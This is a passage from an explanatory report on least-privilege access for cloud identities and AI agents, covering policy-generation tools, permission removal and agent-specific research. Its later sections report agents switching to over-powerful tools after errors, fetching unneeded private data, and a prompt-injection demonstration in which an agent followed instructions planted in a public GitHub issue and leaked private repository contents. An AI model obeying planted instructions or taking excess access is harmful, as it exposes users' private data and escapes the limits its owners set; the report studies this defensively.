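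1. They leave out permissions that the application needs. One of the ten applications needed `kms:GenerateDataKey` indirectly, as in the upload example, and only one of the model's 120 policies for it included that permission.
2. They write resource names or conditions that are too specific. For one program, the model allowed access to settings with "ConfigParameter" in their names, but the setting the program needed had a different name.
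3. They invent parts of the policy. For example, the model used a condition called `redshift-data:DbName`, which does not exist.

Models also lack information about services launched after their training, and AWS added 24 services and 1,760 operations in 2025. The same request can produce a different policy each time, which some companies won't accept for access rules.

The second test used an open-source chatbot that resembles a production system. The researchers replaced the permissions of 12 of its handlers (programs that respond to particular events) with the tool's policies, one handler at a time, and ran realistic tasks. The policies worked for 11 handlers. The remaining handler failed 12 of its 16 tasks. It read its settings through a third-party library, where the tool did not detect the call to AWS.

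The chatbot's developers, whom the paper calls experts, had granted 1.6 times as many actions as the tool. The paper describes this as about 60% fewer actions for the tool, but that ratio means about 37% fewer. The developers gave one handler 339 actions and the tool gave it 70, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference. The tool granted two other handlers more than twice as many actions as the developers did, because it included code in a shared library that those handlers never ran in the tests.

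These counts also favour the tool because they leave out which resources each policy covers. The developers' policies named particular resources, whereas the tool uses a wildcard for any name it can't find in the code. An intruder with one of the tool's policies might be able to perform fewer actions, but on every table in the account.

When the researchers told Claude to use wildcards if unsure, its policies for the chatbot contained 1.4 times as many actions as the tool's. These policies worked in all five trials for 11 of the 12 handlers. For the other handler, Claude found the permission that the tool had missed, but it guessed the resource's name wrongly and only one of the five policies worked. Without the wildcard instruction, Claude's policies worked in all five trials for only one handler.

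### Combining logs and code

Logs and code tend to produce opposite errors. Refining permissions from logs, the method of D'Antoni and colleagues, removes access for work that hasn't happened yet. Code analysis keeps that access, but it also keeps access for code that will never run, and it usually can't tell which of a company's buckets or tables the program will use. It can also grant too little access when a call goes through an unfamiliar library or the map between services is incomplete. Finally, it needs the source code, which a company may not have for software it has bought.

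Filieri and colleagues suggest using their tool to write the first policy, so that an application doesn't have to start with broad access, and then using AWS's log-based tool to find permissions that can be removed. This should work well for resource names. The log might show that the upload function uses only one bucket, and an engineer could then replace the policy's wildcard with that bucket's name. The researchers also plan to read names from the scripts that set up an application, and they propose having a language model add names and conditions to the tool's list of actions. The scripts seem safer, because the model often guessed names wrongly.

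But if the engineer then removes every action missing from the log, the original problem returns and the reporting job fails in January. It would be safer to treat each permission according to the kind of evidence that supports it.

| Found in the code? | Used during the window? | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Regular work | Keep it, and narrow the resources |
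| Yes | No | Rare work, or code that never runs | Ask the owner or check the schedule |
| No | Yes | A call the analysis missed, or someone else using the credentials | Investigate before removing it |
| No | No | An over-grant | Remove it first |

The reporting job's permission to delete sales records is in the last row, assuming its code never calls a delete operation. The ledger and payroll permissions are harder to separate. If all the files are in S3, reading any of them requires `s3:GetObject`. IAM Policy Autopilot would find that the job needs this action, but not which buckets it reads. The log would show no access to either the ledger or the payroll records. A tool that traces bucket names through the code, as ALPS does, could find the ledger's bucket if a programmer had written its name in the code. If the name comes from a setting that someone changes each January, the engineer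 still has to ask the job's owner.

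## How are permissions removed without breaking the systems that rely on them?

A recommendation to remove a permission has no effect, good or bad, until the live policy changes. Tools differ in how much of that change they make themselves. Some only report excess access, while others write a tighter policy for an engineer to install, or install it once an engineer approves. A few remove access without approval.

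### Four degrees of automation

| What the tool does | Example | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports excess access | AWS's last-accessed reports | Write a new policy and install it |
| Proposes a policy | AWS's IAM Access Analyzer | Review the policy, attach it and remove the old one |
| Applies a change after approval | Google's IAM recommender | Review the change and click Apply |
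| Applies a change unasked | Netflix's Repokid | Exempt some roles in advance and restore access that turns out to be needed |

AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* describes a role with three policies. The role has not used any permissions in its policy for Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, so the analyser recommends detaching that policy. It recommends replacing the S3 policy with a narrower one. It also recommends removing two of the four permissions in the Lambda policy and keeping the existing condition on network addresses.

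The engineer then has to attach the two new policies and remove the three old ones. AWS's *Resolve IAM Access Analyzer findings* says to attach the new policies first, so that the role never loses access it uses. Permissions from all attached policies add up, so the role keeps its excess permissions until the old policies are removed. AWS does not propose replacement policies for users in a group, roles created through its company login service, or policies that list the actions they do not cover.

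Google's tool makes the change itself after an administrator approves it. According to Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations*, the administrator sees which permissions the identity would lose and which ones the prediction model kept. In one example, revoking a Compute Admin role that a service account has not used for 90 days would remove 708 permissions. The administrator approves a lasting policy change, unlike an agent's user, who answers a prompt about a single action.

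A customer can automate the approval too. Google Cloud publishes commands that apply all of a project's recommendations at once. Its *Role recommendations best practices* suggests that a customer might apply most recommendations automatically and review only those that involve particular roles or change more than a certain number of permissions. That numerical limit would not protect the reporting job, which would break in January if it lost just its permission to read the ledger.

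### How Repokid removed access

Netflix went further and removed permissions by default. Travis McPeak, one of Repokid's developers, described the process in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018). When a developer created an application, Netflix's deployment tool gave it its own AWS role with a standard set of mostly harmless permissions. The security team reviewed requests for anything unusual or dangerous. After a set period, Repokid identified the permissions the application had not used and replaced its policy with one that left them out. An application that nobody used any more eventually lost all its permissions.

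The project's manual, Netflix's *Repokid*, describes how the tool chooses, delays and reverses removals:

1. **Choosing roles.** By default, Repokid skips roles less than 90 days old. It also skips roles on a blocklist, which is meant for work that includes rare but necessary actions.
2. **Finding the excess.** It compares each role's policies with AWS's record of the services the role has used. It rewrites only inline policies, which belong to a single role, so a change to one role does not affect others.
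3. **Waiting.** A company can schedule removals instead of making them immediately. The default delay is seven days, and a role can have an opt-out.
4. **Restoring.** Repokid stores the versions of each role's inline policies that it finds or replaces, and an engineer can restore one with a single command.

tl;dr sec's *Netflix’s Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, a summary of a talk by two Netflix engineers, adds that Repokid rolled back a removal if it detected a failure. In 2018 Netflix was still working on how to notify developers and let them postpone or block a change.

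Removing permissions by whole service, rather than by individual action, is safer but less thorough. If the reporting job's files are all in S3, Repokid would keep all its S3 permissions. The January run would succeed, but the job could still delete sales records. tl;dr sec lists CloudTrail, which can show individual actions, as a second source of data, so Netflix may have removed permissions more selectively in practice.

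McPeak told Farrow that the approach eventually produces perfect least-privilege policies because the application uses every permission that remains. That is true only if the application needs exactly the permissions it uses. McPeak also said that relatively few applications used their permissions too rarely for the method to work, and that Netflix reviewed those by hand. The interview includes no figure for how often removals broke an application.

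Repokid also needs a role that can rewrite the inline policies of any other role in every account it manages. An attacker who took over Repokid could use that permission to give a role full administrator rights. A tool that reports excess access without removing it only needs to read policies and logs, so moving to automatic removal creates a new and very powerful non-human identity.

Repokid now appears dormant. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded Repokid's last code change on July 20, 2023, although Netflix had not archived the project as of May 2025. These records don't show whether Netflix still removes permissions automatically with other software. McPeak, who had left Netflix and was advising the vendor Ermetic, pointed out in Security Boulevard's *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (2021) that a company running such a tool needs engineers who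 understand it well enough to update and repair it. Slides by Moolrajani (2023) describe another automated tool, a generator that rewrites AWS roles' policies every week from 90 days of data.

### Testing a change against old requests

A company can test a tighter policy by replaying old requests against it. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, Google's simulator fetches access attempts from the last 90 days and evaluates each one under both the current and proposed policies. It then lists the attempts whose results differ. Evaluating the attempts under the current policies, instead of using the logged results, keeps other recent policy changes from distorting the comparison.

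Replay is most useful for policies engineers write by hand, because it can catch a mistyped name or a forgotten permission. It adds less to Google's own recommendations, which are already based on the same 90 days of data. Neither tool would have a record of the reporting job's January read.

The simulator also fails if a project has more than 5,000 log entries for the period, or about 56 a day. Even the quietest AWS role that D'Antoni and colleagues tested made about 65,000 requests in three months. Google's command-line version replays only the latest 1,000 entries, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*. That would cover less than a day and a half of that role's requests.

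The simulator supports only certain resources, such as storage buckets, databases and virtual machines, and it can't evaluate grants with conditions. It can also miss programs that rely on another program's access. If one program holds a role and passes a restricted token to another, removing the role cuts off both, but the simulator does not report the second program's loss.

### Which identities to start with

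Token Security recommends starting with one workload, one owner and one policy change that the team can test. It also recommends a canary, a change made to a small part of a system before the rest. For example, if ten copies of a program share a role, an engineer could give one copy a separate role with the tighter policy and watch it for a few weeks.

Google advises starting with the service accounts that could do the most harm. It gives priority to its default service accounts, many of which have the powerful Editor role, and to roles that let an identity increase its own access or impersonate accounts in other projects.

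These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because leaving a permission in place and removing it carry different risks. An unused administrator role on a test system may be a serious risk if someone steals its key, but removing it would not interrupt any customer's work, so it is a good one to start with. A payment system's recovery role is also dangerous if stolen, but removing it by mistake could be disastrous, so the team should practise restoring access first.

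### Disabling before deleting

When an entire account looks unused, Google Cloud recommends disabling it before deleting it. If someone still needs the account, an administrator can enable it again with all its grants intact. A deleted account can be restored only within 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*. A new account with the same name gets a different identity, so none of the old grants apply to it.

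This precaution matters because even the list of unused accounts can be wrong. Google Cloud's *Find unused service accounts* warns that usage metrics omit requests made with API keys bound to a service account, so an account in daily use may appear unused.

Google Cloud advises waiting at least 24 hours after disabling an account before deleting it. A day is long enough to find out whether a nightly backup needs the account, but not a monthly one. A disabled account does little harm, so a company could leave it disabled for a year to catch yearly jobs too. On AWS, an engineer can similarly block one permission by adding an explicit denial. If a job fails, deleting the denial restores the permission.

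*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how deleting a credential too early disrupted Cloudflare's storage service, R2. Engineers were replacing the key that R2 used to reach its underlying storage system. They installed the new key on a development copy of R2 by mistake, then deleted the old key while the production copy still needed it. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed.

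The deletion took time to spread through the system, so the errors began an hour after the engineers finished. Once an alert went off, they needed another 51 minutes to find the cause. They were replacing a key, but tightening a permission also depends on knowing whether anything still relies on the old access. Cloudflare now requires its engineers to confirm from the storage system's logs that the new key is in use before they delete the old one.

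### Watching for failures and restoring access

Denied requests are the most direct sign that a permission was removed by mistake. A denial could also be the new policy stopping an intruder, so an engineer has to check what made each request. According to tl;dr sec, Netflix's monitoring alerted the security team both to possible attacks and to developers who lacked access they needed.

The right logging has to be on before permissions are removed, including CloudTrail's data events if the job reads files in S3. Application errors are a useful second source of evidence, but some programs keep running after they are denied access. If the reporting job treats a missing ledger as empty, it could finish normally and send the finance team a report with the wrong totals.

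To restore access quickly, an engineer needs the old policy and a record of when it changed. Google lets administrators revert a project-level recommendation from its history for 90 days. If an engineer removes the reporting job's ledger access on October 1, that option will have expired by January 2, when the job fails. The engineer will then have to work out which role was removed and grant it again by hand. Repokid also stores old policy versions, and its manual mentions no time limit for restoring them.

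Restoring an old policy also brings back its over-grants and may undo useful later changes. Once the job is running again, the engineer should keep only the missing permission from what was restored. Since February 2026, Google has let users grant themselves missing permissions from an error message, according to Google Cloud's *IAM release notes*. That could help a developer who sees the error, but a scheduled job may fail at night when nobody is watching.

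### Policies defined in code

Many companies describe their cloud systems in code and use a tool such as Terraform to make the cloud match. The next deployment may then undo a permission change made in the cloud provider's console.

Suppose an engineer uses the console to replace the reporting job's broad policy with a narrow one, but the company's code still attaches the broad policy to the job's role. At the next deployment, Terraform will attach the broad policy again, which restores all the job's old access even if the narrow policy stays in place. Similarly, if an engineer restores the ledger permission in the console as an emergency repair but the code still omits it, the next deployment may remove it again.

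The solution is to remove permissions by changing the code that defines them. Google Cloud's *Using Recommendations for Infrastructure as Code* describes a pipeline in which a scheduled program fetches recommendations, finds the matching lines in the Terraform files and opens a pull request (a proposed code change). A person reviews and merges it, and a build service applies it to the cloud. This keeps the code and the cloud consistent, and the repository records who approved the change and the previous policy.

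Google's version is a prototype for Terraform 0.12, an old release. It does not support modules or loops, which companies use to avoid repeating code, so a company with a large codebase would have to adapt it.

Checks in the pipeline can stop a developer from putting broad access back. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer updates* introduced a check that a new policy grants no additional permissions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update* added checks for public access and for specific actions a company wants to prevent, such as deleting an important activity log. Each check returns a pass or fail before deployment. AWS suggests automatically approving policies that meet the company's standards and having people inspect the others.

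These checks look for too much access, so a policy that allows nothing would pass them. To catch missing permissions, the pipeline also has to run the application under its new policy, including rare tasks such as the ledger read. AWS warns that the pipeline's own role can look unused between deployments, and that trimming it may prevent the company from later changing or deleting the storage buckets it created.

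### Who pays for a mistake

The owner of a program has little reason to volunteer to remove its permissions. Having too few can stop the program immediately, while the whole company shares the harm if excess permissions make a breach worse. McPeak told Farrow that developers have no built-in reminder or incentive to remove permissions they no longer need.

*Today, I broke production* is Adeboye's first-hand account of stopping a whole data-processing pipeline while tightening the policy on a storage bucket. Adeboye had overlooked a service account that had to write to the bucket in the job's last stage. The story has no outside confirmation, but it shows why telling an owner that a permission is "unused" is not enough to reassure them.

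A simple calculation shows when removal is worth the risk to the company as a whole. Over the next year, removal has the lower expected cost if

*p* × *c* × *t* < *q* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the program will need the permission, *c* is the cost of an hour's outage, and *t* is the number of hours it takes to notice the failure and restore access. On the other side, *q* is the chance that someone misuses the identity, and *d* is the extra damage the permission would allow.

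Suppose a program has a 5% chance of needing a permission, and an outage costs $10,000 an hour. If restoring access takes eight hours, the expected cost of removing the permission is $4,000. With a 1% chance of misuse and $200,000 of extra damage, the expected cost of keeping it is $2,000, so the owner is right to object to removal. If the team can restore access in half an hour, the expected cost of removal falls to $250 and the team should remove the permission. Ranking permissions by risk also helps, by identifying those worth removing even when restoring access is slow. If misuse would cause $2 million of extra damage, the expected cost of keeping the permission is $20,000, which exceeds the cost of removal even with an eight-hour repair.

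These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate *q*. Even when the calculation favours removal, the owner may object, because the owner's team bears the $250 cost and receives only part of the benefit. Netflix reduced the owner's share of the work by letting developers regain a permission after a short conversation with the security team. A full review was unnecessary because Repokid would remove the permission again if they did not use it.

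Restoring a permission quickly does not always undo the harm from removing it. If a backup role loses its access and nobody notices for a month, the backups from that month will still be missing after the access is restored. It can also become too easy to get access back. If a security team grants every request after a quick conversation, any unnecessary permission it restores is available to anyone who takes over the program until a later clean-up removes it.

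### What vendors claim

Some advertising suggests more automation than the products provide. AWS told security teams in its June 2024 launch notice that they could "automate how they rightsize permissions", but the workflows it described notify developers, who then make the changes. On its current product page, AWS also promises to automate permissions management through workflows that alert teams. Sonrai Security, which sells a competing product, correctly says that Access Analyzer doesn't remove permissions itself.

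Other vendors document a similar division of labour. GitGuardian flags non-human identities on AWS, Microsoft Entra and Okta that have broader permissions than they use, and raises the severity of any problem with an administrator identity. Its release note presents these findings as information customers can use to reduce access. Apono's *Investigate and resolve overprivileged access* adds guided options to quarantine an identity, delete it or reduce its permissions. An administrator starts from an assessment and works through the issues, so the process is closer to Google's Apply button than to Repokid.

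Customer statements are weak evidence that removal is safe. On AWS's product page, the software company GoTo says policy checks in its deployment pipeline cut processing times from days to minutes. This may be a real benefit, but the checks apply to new code, and GoTo gives no count of permissions removed or programs broken. The tests of AWS's tools by D'Antoni, Filieri and their colleagues are much more informative, but they were done by AWS's own researchers and did not follow live systems through a year of removals.

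Microsoft's withdrawal of Entra Permissions Management is evidence that doesn't come from a vendor's test, but it is hard to interpret. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, took the lack of a direct replacement as a sign that few customers may have adopted the product. If so, customers may have distrusted its recommendations, or found it too expensive or too much work.

A buyer could learn more by checking a tool's recommendations against a year of activity on the buyer's own accounts before allowing any removals. Agents would need a separate trial even if the tool did well on service accounts. Repokid by default skips roles less than 90 days old, so a tool with the same settings would never remove permissions from a role created for an agent that exists for one afternoon.

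## Why is past behaviour a poor guide to what an AI agent needs?

An AI agent's logs are weaker evidence of what it needs than a service account's, even if the agent keeps the same role for a year. The reporting job runs the same code every month, so its requests in March are a good guide to its requests in April. An agent's code lists the tools it can call, but a language model reads the task and then decides which tools to use and in what order.

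### A new program for every task

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect puts together a new one each time. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking work on it. The only GitLab access the agent needs is to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access.

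Neither code analysis nor a log would reveal those limits. The agent's code includes a web browser tool, through which the agent can do anything in GitLab that the user can. A log of the first task would show a comment, so a policy based on that log would also let the agent comment during the second task.

Let *N*(*t*) be the permissions that task *t* needs. If the agent used only what it needed, a log of *n* tasks would give the policy

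*N*(*t*₁) ∪ *N*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *N*(*t*ₙ)

Suppose an agent handled 12 tasks last month, and each needed two permissions that none of the others did. A policy based on that month's activity would contain 24 permissions. During any one task, 22 of them would be over-grants, and a thirteenth task that needed a different permission would still fail. Observing the agent for longer would cover more kinds of task, but it would also add over-grants to every task.

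In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, the user first asks for a summary of issues, then asks the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The request after that may involve a different repository.

The same task can require different permissions depending on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from a set of records. It can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service, but only the second option requires permission to disclose them. If the agent used the hosted service last month, the log contains a disclosure that the task didn't require.

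Past behaviour is a better guide for some agents than for others. An agent that only sorts support tickets has fairly stable needs, while a general assistant may get a new kind of request every hour.

### Agents often use more access than a task requires

The formula above assumes that the agent used only what each task needed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires. To answer a question about someone's calendar, an ordinary tool might read only the calendar, while a powerful one can also open email and files.

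The researchers made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and counted how often an agent used a powerful tool within five turns before it had tried every ordinary tool. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made this much more likely. For example, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

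Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the same scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The first call to the ordinary HR tool returns an error because the service is down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The agent could instead use a more powerful tool that writes directly to the employee database and skips the usual checks.

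| Model | Powerful tool used too early, original test | Used too early, rerun | Used at any point, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

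The last column is higher for most models because it includes cases where the agent tried all three ordinary tools once and gave up on them, although a second attempt would have worked. It is also the most relevant column for a tool that learns from logs, which keeps any permission the agent has used, whatever the agent tried first.

These rates overstate what would happen in normal operation, because real services don't fail on every first call. When nothing failed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. But one such choice in a log is enough to justify a permission. If an agent picks the powerful tool in 6% of tasks, independently each time, a log of 50 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one such choice.

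Better instructions help models complete tasks without powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, and added a note to each tool's description on how powerful the tool was. With both changes, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. With the notes alone, most models that had been switching to powerful tools too early still switched, but only after trying every ordinary tool.

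Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed restraint but completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. General safety training is not a reliable remedy either. Yang and colleagues found that one such method made Qwen2.5-7B refuse far more harmful requests but raised its rate of choosing powerful tools too early from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted least privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

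Agents also read more private data than they need. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools for each area. A request for a bank balance needs one call, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and the savings account. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the literal request required, and made about 0.7 extra calls per request.

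The wording of the request made the biggest difference. The researchers wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all requiring the same tools. Models made almost no extra calls for the precise versions but called about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for the vague ones. An agent's logs can therefore differ between two users who want the same thing.

Some of the extra calls may have been useful, since a person who asks a vague question might welcome more information. Human reviewers rated 340 of these calls: 71.2% were unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. DeepSeek-v3 made the fewest extra calls but also missed the most tools it needed, so its low score is not clear evidence of restraint.

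Zhang and colleagues suggest that models behave as if missing a needed tool were worse than calling an unneeded one. Let θ be the chance that the task needs a tool, *m* the cost of leaving it out and *x* the cost of calling it unnecessarily. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost if

θ > *x* / (*m* + *x*)

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. The researchers say this interpretation fits their results, but they have not shown that models reason this way.

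Their most important result for automated clean-up is that spare permissions led the models to make extra calls. When the prompt listed exactly the tools a task needed, the models made hardly any extra calls. When it also listed unneeded tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion. Unlike a service account's code, an agent may behave differently when it has a spare permission. In the notation used earlier, *U* partly depends on *G*. A broad grant can therefore produce log entries that later lead a clean-up tool to keep the grant.

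### Injected instructions look like normal use

An agent may also use a permission because an attacker told it to. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in material it reads. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how this could expose private repositories. The company, which sells security tools for agents, ran the demonstration on repositories set up for the purpose, though some later accounts treat it as a real attack.

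The researchers used an account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue in a public repository, so they posted one with instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent followed the planted instructions, opened the private repositories and published what it found in a public pull request. The leaked details included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

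The agent could read the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. The demonstration did not rely on a bug in GitHub's MCP server, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Claude Desktop, the application the researchers used, normally asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

A log of this incident would show an agent reading issues and files and opening a pull request, all with permissions it held. A tool such as IAM-PolicyRefiner has to preserve every allowed request in the log, so its new policy would keep the access to private repositories and leave the owner open to the same attack. An attacker can contaminate this log just by posting text where the agent will read it, without first stealing credentials as the thief did in the earlier example of the teaching assistants'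 policy.

Such entries are hard to filter out because agents are supposed to act on some of what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent summarising one issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. In that case too, the agent opens something the user did not mention because of text in an issue. A reviewer would need to see the user's request next to the log to tell the two cases apart.

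GitHub (2025) later began scanning agents' tool calls in public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. This would catch a leaked access token but not a leaked salary, which is not a credential. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the leak, although the user would have needed a different token to fix the failing build.

### AgentGuardian and the case for learning from behaviour

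Learning from behaviour should work best for an agent with a narrow job and a clean log. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTGUARDIAN*, built a system for this situation. It records an agent's work during a trial period in which people give it only legitimate tasks, and then learns three kinds of limit:

1. **The order of tool calls.** The system draws a graph of the recorded sequences. An agent may search the web after reading a file, for example, only if it did so during the trial.
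2. **The inputs to each tool.** The system groups similar inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, such as file names in a certain folder. A language model then merges overlapping patterns.
3. **Numerical limits.** These include the hours of the day, the length of the text and the processing time.

After the trial, the system checks every tool call against these limits. The patterns let the agent work with new file names and topics, much as wildcards do in a refined AWS policy. The graph restricts sequences of calls that a list of permissions would allow.

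The researchers tested the system on two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary and one that diagnoses computer problems. For each, they created 100 legitimate requests, using 60 for learning and 40 for testing. They added ten bad requests per application, some malicious and some merely malformed.

| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests accepted | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
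| Legitimate requests refused | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Legitimate requests that failed because of the model's mistakes | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

Four of the eight refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, up to ten times the expected length. The other four involved a sequence of steps that had not come up in the trial. In the six runs in the last row, the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and the system flagged these actions as violations. Flagging them was probably right, but the users still would not have got their results. In all, 14 of the 80 legitimate requests (17.5%) failed.

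With so few tests, the true error rates could be quite different. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 30% for accepting bad requests and about 5% to 19% for refusing legitimate ones. Some of the bad requests were also easy to recognise. One had an email address with two @ signs, and another asked for research from the year 2028. An attacker would supply a valid address, and a personal Gmail account might not stand out because the legitimate examples included one.

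The patterns can be looser than they appear. One pattern in the paper is meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders, but as printed it has a third option that matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read `./payroll/salaries.txt`. Patterns learned from ten requests accepted almost any input, while those learned from 60 were noticeably tighter.

The results are still encouraging for agents like these two, whose users fill in the same few fields each time. They are weaker evidence for a general assistant, because the test requests were variations on the same tasks as the training requests. Even with that similarity, four legitimate runs took a path that had not appeared in training. The method also assumes that nobody injects instructions during the trial. The researchers suggest having IT staff review rare inputs or discarding them, though discarding them could remove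 legitimate ones too.

Changing the model can make the learned limits outdated even if the tasks stay the same. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the number of legitimate runs that went wrong because of the model rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT support. A company that upgrades its model would probably have to repeat the trial. *VEPA* (2026) instead keeps revising an agent's rules during use, which means weighing each repair against the risk of breaking behaviour the old rules handled correctly.

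### When neither of two permissions is smaller

Some tasks have several correct sets of permissions, but least privilege has so far meant matching *G* to *N* as if each task had only one. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish to show which operations each permission allows.

Let *T* be the operations a task requires and *A*(*F*) all the operations that a set of permissions *F* allows. *F* is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*), and minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what *F* allows. Two minimal sets are incomparable when each allows something the other does not. An agent that reads the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, could use either of these permissions:

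| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Neither permission is the least privilege in general, because a company worried about damage to its data might prefer the second, while one worried about leaks might prefer the first.

Such ties are common in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data in services such as Teams. Xu found more than one minimal choice for 29.8% of 493 tasks in which a program acts for a user at work, and for 30.7% of 450 tasks in which it acts under its own identity. For Google, the share was only 3.2% of 2,822 tasks, which Xu attributes to finer-grained permissions. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so real agents may meet such ties more or less often than these percentages.

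Minimal permission choices for the same task can allow very different numbers of operations. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings were equal for 67.4% of the incomparable pairs in the first group of tasks and 74.4% in the second, so they seldom show which permission to choose.

A log also can't show which of two incomparable permissions would be better, because it records only the one the agent had. IAM-PolicyRefiner can't switch from one to the other, since the new policy must never allow anything the old one refused. If an administrator originally granted `bigquery`, the tool could narrow that grant but would never propose the read-only alternative.

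Xu also asked six models to choose the permission that granted the least additional authority. They picked a minimal option in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, which suggests that models can recognise excess authority when asked to and when no tools are failing. But they picked the option with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In a separate test that repeated each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in 73.7% of cases. Two copies of the same agent could therefore leave logs that support different permissions.

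Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A provider could also remove a tie by creating a permission that covers only the operations the two existing ones share.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Even if each agent has exactly the permissions its work requires, agents together may be able to do something nobody intended. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent can't read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. The second is composition, where what an agent can do includes what it can get other agents to do.

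In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests access to a restricted financial release and another decides on the request. The requesting agent puts evidence in a review queue. The deciding agent reads the evidence and puts its decision in another queue, and an approval unlocks the release. The requesting agent can't approve anything, and the deciding agent can't read the release. But the requesting agent writes the evidence, so an attacker who took control of that agent could mislead the deciding agent into granting access.

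As with the build account that could impersonate others, comparing the permissions granted with those used would not reveal the problem. Limiting what one agent may combine in a session might not help either, because the permissions belong to two agents.

Parisel's measure of an agent's reach resembles the earlier formula for chains of identities:

*E*(*i*) = the union of *G*(*j*) for every agent *j* that *i* can influence, including *i* itself

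Here, *i* can influence another agent without having to act as it, by writing something that agent reads or by exchanging messages with it. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, since an agent's reply could contain injected instructions.

Nearly every agent in a large company might influence nearly every other under that definition, so Parisel counts only links that span distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. The distance between two different resources is

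*d* = *F* × 2^(−(2*D* + 1))

where *D* is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In the example, finance and engineering belong to the same division, one level below the top, so *D* is 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, *d* is about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources within one finance team have a *D* of 3 and a distance of only 0.014. Parisel sets the threshold at the finance–engineering distance. The link from the requesting agent to the deciding agent counts because the first handles a finance report and the second also reads an engineering policy.

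Parisel then looks for three warning signs among the linked agents:

- An agent that approves access can influence the agent that receives it.
- An agent that receives access can influence the one that approves it, as in the example.
- A chain of influence brings together access to areas that the company wants to keep apart.

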